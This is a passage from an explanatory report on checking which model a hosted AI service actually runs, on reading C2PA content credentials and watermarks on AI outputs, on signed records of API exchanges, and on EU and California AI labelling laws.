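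Other proposals need the developer's cooperation. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an auditor gets access to a model before launch and trains a small add-on that makes summaries of the model's reasoning favour a secret set of words. The auditor can later look for those words. This checks only the summary, so a provider could still use a different model to produce the answer.

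*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) lets customers recompute parts of a closed model's work inside a TEE and compare the results with recorded hashes. Because the provider makes those hashes, a match shows only that its records are consistent with the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) uses cryptographic proofs that a customer can check without the weights. In one run, which covered five of the computation's 163 sections, the provider's work for a single inference took about 13.9 hours and checking took 46 seconds. If a provider cheated in only one section, a random choice of five would include it about 3% of the time. Either method would be more useful if an outside evaluator had recorded a hash or similar fingerprint of the weights it tested.

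### Services that treat tests differently

All of these tests depend on the service treating test requests like any others. Cai and colleagues warn that a provider may recognise likely test questions and send only those to the promised model. Suppose a test catches a dishonest service 99% of the time and passes an honest one 99% of the time, so an honest service is 99 times as likely to pass as a dishonest one. If the dishonest service recognises the test half the time and uses the promised model when it does, it passes about 50% of the time, and an honest service is then only about twice as likely to pass.

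Fixed sets of questions are the easiest tests for a provider to recognize, particularly once researchers publish them. Customers can reduce this risk by testing replies to their own ordinary requests, which both API-TAIL and recomputation with a shared seed allow. They should also repeat the test, because a provider can change models at any time. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing a few test questions into normal use every day or every few thousand requests. They also noticed that several resellers had started displaying "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages. Such a badge is only the reseller's own claim unless it links to recent results from an independent tester.

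## Reading provenance labels on AI outputs

A newspaper editor who receives a picture from a stranger can look for a label that the generating tool attached when it made the file. The editor can't send test requests to the service that produced the picture, and models are poor at recognising their own outputs.

Provenance labels come in two main kinds. A content credential is a signed record, attached to a file, of the signer's claims about how the file was made. The format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a generator spreads through the content itself. People normally can't notice it, but a detector can.

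| | Content credential | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the claim | Whoever signs: a generator, a camera or an editing program | The company that runs the generator |
| What it can express | A list of statements about tools, times and edits | Often little more than which generator made the content |
| Who can check it | Anyone with C2PA software and a list of trusted signers | Whoever has the detector, often only the company |
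| After copying | Survives an exact copy, but not a screenshot or a website that drops attached data | Usually survives both |
| After editing | Stops matching the file, unless the editing program adds a new signed record | Survives light edits and weakens with heavier ones |

### Reading one credential

The signed unit in a credential is a manifest. It contains assertions, which are statements about things such as who made the file, what device they used and how the file was later edited. An early version of the C2PA specification describes assertions as "trust signals" that a person can use to judge the file. The manifest also contains a claim, which refers to the assertions, and the signer signs this claim.

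Suppose the editor's picture shows a flooded street and has a credential from an image generator. The editor's software takes four steps:

1. It checks the signature on the claim.
2. It checks whether the signer's certificate traces back to a trust list. C2PA (2025) describes one list for signers and another for time-stamp authorities, which vouch for when a signature was made. With a trusted time-stamp, the credential can remain valid after the certificate expires. The software should also check whether anyone has revoked the certificate.
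3. It hashes the picture and compares the result with the hash in the manifest, which C2PA calls a hard binding. A mismatch means that somebody changed the picture or moved the credential from another file.
4. It displays the assertions. In this case, they state that an AI model created the picture on Tuesday and that someone cropped it an hour later.

The first three steps have definite right answers, but none of them tests whether the assertions in the fourth are true. C2PA's *Content Credentials* makes the signer's identity the basis for trust, so the editor has to decide whether this signer is honest and whether its software records events correctly. Even an accurate record can mislead, for example when a camera correctly signs a photograph of a printed fake.

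The editor should also check the label for what each tool did. If a photographer uses an AI program to remove noise from a real photograph, the program may add its own manifest. That manifest supports the claim that the program processed the picture, but not that it generated the flood.

### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera in firmware released on 27 August 2025 and confirmed a flaw eight days later. Nikon intended the service mainly for media organisations and creators whose work has to be highly trustworthy.

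Adam Horshack, a photographer, found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could sign image data it had not captured. He first got the camera to sign a picture from a second camera, which had no certificate. He later produced a signed, AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, and an online checker accepted it. His account appears in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*. The signature, signer and file hash were all in order, but the credential gave a false origin for the picture.

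Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). Later that month, Nikon emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, and that credentials on existing images "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers lost their credentials too, but Nikon had little choice because an abused signature looked the same as a proper one.

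Revoking the certificates did not immediately solve the problem. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that the available checking tools did not check for revoked certificates by default, so they still accepted Horshack's images. When he made the tools check for revocation, the images failed. The C2PA specification lists revocation among the things to validate, and Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checker, to make that check the default. Cameras that already had a certificate could also keep signing images until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud service.

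Before relying on a checker's "valid" result, an editor should find out whether the checker uses the trust list and checks for revocations.

### How a watermark works

Text loses any attached record when someone pastes it into an email, but a watermark in the choice of words is copied along with the text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a simple version in 2023. Before the model picks each token, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. It then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. A person writing without the key will use green tokens about half the time.

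The detector, which has the key, counts the green tokens G among the T tokens of a text and computes

z = (G − T/2) ÷ (½ × √T)

In a text of 200 tokens, a person would use about 100 green ones. If the detector finds 140, z is about 5.7. With a cutoff of 4, the formula predicts a false alarm for about one unmarked text in 32,000. If someone then rewrites half of the text and the count falls to 120, z falls to 2.8, and the detector reports no watermark even though the model wrote the other half.

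False alarms can be more common than the formula predicts. Fernandez and colleagues found in 2023 that repeated phrases can cause this, because the detector counts the same evidence several times, and they proposed tests that correct for it. Even a false-alarm rate of one in 32,000 would produce about 31 false accusations at a university that screens a million essays.

In this scheme, publishing the key would let outsiders check the watermark but also make it easier to remove or forge, so companies tend to control the detector themselves. Google, for example, lets people ask its Gemini app whether an image carries its SynthID watermark. The answer is again self-attestation, because Google places the watermark, runs the detector and reports the result.

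### Labels lost, removed and forged

Social media platforms often fail to pass labels on to their users. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a content credential to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers, in the description, that the video was not real. In the same month Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported that it had placed 516 AI-generated posts on five platforms, which labelled about 30% of them. These tests measured what viewers could see, so some unlabelled posts may have come from a tool that attached no credential, while in other cases the platform may have read the credential but not displayed it.

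Watermarks survive ordinary use better, but researchers have removed them deliberately. In 2025 Kassis and Hengartner tested UnMarker, a removal method, against seven image watermarks without access to the detectors. The detectors found even the most resistant watermark in at most 43% of the altered images. The winners of a removal contest at the NeurIPS conference reported removing 95.7% of the watermarks with little visible damage to the images.

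Forgery is a separate danger. Müller and colleagues showed in 2025 that for one family of image watermarks, an attacker needs only one marked image to put the same mark on a real photograph. All of these experiments used particular research schemes, so the rates may not hold for commercial watermarks. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that a watermark will survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

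C2PA addresses lost credentials by combining the two kinds of label. As TechInformed explains, software can use a watermark or a fingerprint of the image to find a copy of the credential stored elsewhere. If the image has since been cropped or compressed, its hash won't match the one in the recovered credential, and someone has to compare the image with the original.

### What a missing label is worth

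The following rates are invented. Suppose a generator attaches a credential to every image it makes, and 30% of those images still have it when they reach the editor. Suppose also that one in 10,000 images from other sources has a valid-looking credential from that generator, because of theft or a flaw like Nikon's. Before checking, the editor thinks there is a 20% chance that the picture came from the generator.

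| What the editor finds | If the generator made it | If it did not | Likelihood ratio | Probability after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A valid credential | 30% | 0.01% | 3,000 | 99.9% |
| No credential | 70% | 99.99% | 0.70 | 15% |

A valid credential nearly settles the question, but a missing one lowers the probability only from 20% to 15%. A missing credential is even less informative if the editor wants to know whether any AI made the picture. If half of all AI images come from tools that attach no credential, and 30% of the rest keep theirs, 85% of AI images will arrive without one, and its absence will lower the probability only from 20% to about 17.5%.

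A missing label would mean more if labels rarely got lost. If 95% of them survived, a missing label would lower the editor's 20% to about 1%. A company that checks files inside its own system, where nothing strips or recompresses them, may be in that position.

A provenance label is weaker evidence when someone has a reason to fake it. Few people would forge a watermark to make their own holiday photographs look artificial, but a politician caught on camera might have a strong reason to add one to a genuine photograph and then cite it as proof that the photograph is fake. If the politician would always do this, a detected watermark is no evidence that the picture is artificial.

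Senator Josh Becker warned that visible labels lead people to assume that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, whether or not either is true (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1000 (Becker)*, 2026).

### Signed records of API exchanges

Customers who use a model through an API may want a signed record of each exchange, showing which request led to which reply. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a way to add one to existing services without changing the rest of the reply:

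1. The customer's software asks for a signed record. It can include a random number, and it can mark the record as required, so that a service that cannot supply one should return an error.
2. The service hashes the request and the complete reply, then signs the two hashes together.
3. The customer's software computes both hashes from its own copies and checks the signature against a list of signers it trusts.

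Many services send a reply in pieces as the model writes it. AEX links these pieces in a chain of hashes, like the one in a Trusted Platform Module. The chain starts from the hash of the request, and any change to the pieces or their order is detectable. If someone cuts the reply short, the final signature is missing.

Requests also pass through gateways that add settings or rewrite prompts. In AEX, a trusted gateway signs a receipt that links the hash of the request it received to the hash of the one it sent on. The customer can cover only certain fields of the request and can record that a field was absent, which prevents a gateway from adding it without being detected.

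Guan is unusually explicit about the limits. The record does not prove that:

- the reply is true;
- the service used no hidden prompts or hidden searches;
- the service used particular weights or hardware;
- a gateway's rewriting was reasonable.

If the signer is dishonest, the record proves only that this signer signed it.

Those limits matter less for the resellers described earlier. If OpenAI signed its replies in this way, a reseller that answered with a small open model could not produce OpenAI's signature, and a customer who insisted on it would notice at once. The signature would have to cover the field that names the model, because otherwise the reseller could request a cheaper OpenAI model instead. A signature from the reseller would prove little. If the customer suspects OpenAI itself, the record can't show whether the reply came from the promised weights, because OpenAI could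 sign a reply from any other weights too.

The record could still help in a dispute, because a signature would stop the company from later denying which model name it put in the reply.

AEX is a prototype. Guan tested it on one computer, with a simulator in place of a language model. All 60 automated tests passed, and checking a record typically took between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds. The overhead of signing is therefore unlikely to be an obstacle, but providers would have to agree to sign.

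### What European and Californian law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that it is artificial. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) confirms that the transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, a deadline that has now passed. The Act separately requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that they have done so.

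The Act doesn't prescribe a technique, but the Commission published a more specific voluntary code in June. According to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), signatories agree to use several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations had signed by early August.

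California's AI Transparency Act also took effect in August, and the legislature rewrote it on 30 September through a bill called SB 1000. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that the law now applies to public generators of any size, where it previously covered only those with more than a million monthly users. It no longer requires providers to offer a visible label. The text of the bill, available from CalMatters (2026), requires a hidden label in images, video and audio, but not in text. As far as is technically feasible, the label must give:

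- the provider's name;
- the name and version of the system;
- the time and date;
- a unique identifier;
- whether the system created or altered the content.

The label must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which is hard to reconcile with the removal experiments, and many cases will probably depend on what counts as "technically feasible". Providers must offer a free tool that reads their labels, or direct users to a suitable one made by someone else. A negative result from such a tool may rule out only one company's labels.

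*California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office, states that large platforms must also let users inspect provenance information from January 2027, and that cameras and other recording devices must begin embedding it in 2028. If platforms comply, fewer labels should be lost before they reach the reader, so a missing label will be somewhat better evidence that none was attached.

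Neither law requires an independent auditor to test a provider's labels regularly. The European Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most others, and people can file complaints. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker. The Commission acknowledges that enforcement will depend on member states appointing these authorities and giving them enough resources.

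In California, the Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue providers for $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court counted one violation a day, a year would cost a provider about $1.8 million. These officials are independent of the providers, but they need a reason to investigate. Outsiders can help by generating content with a provider's system, checking for the required label, and reporting the results.
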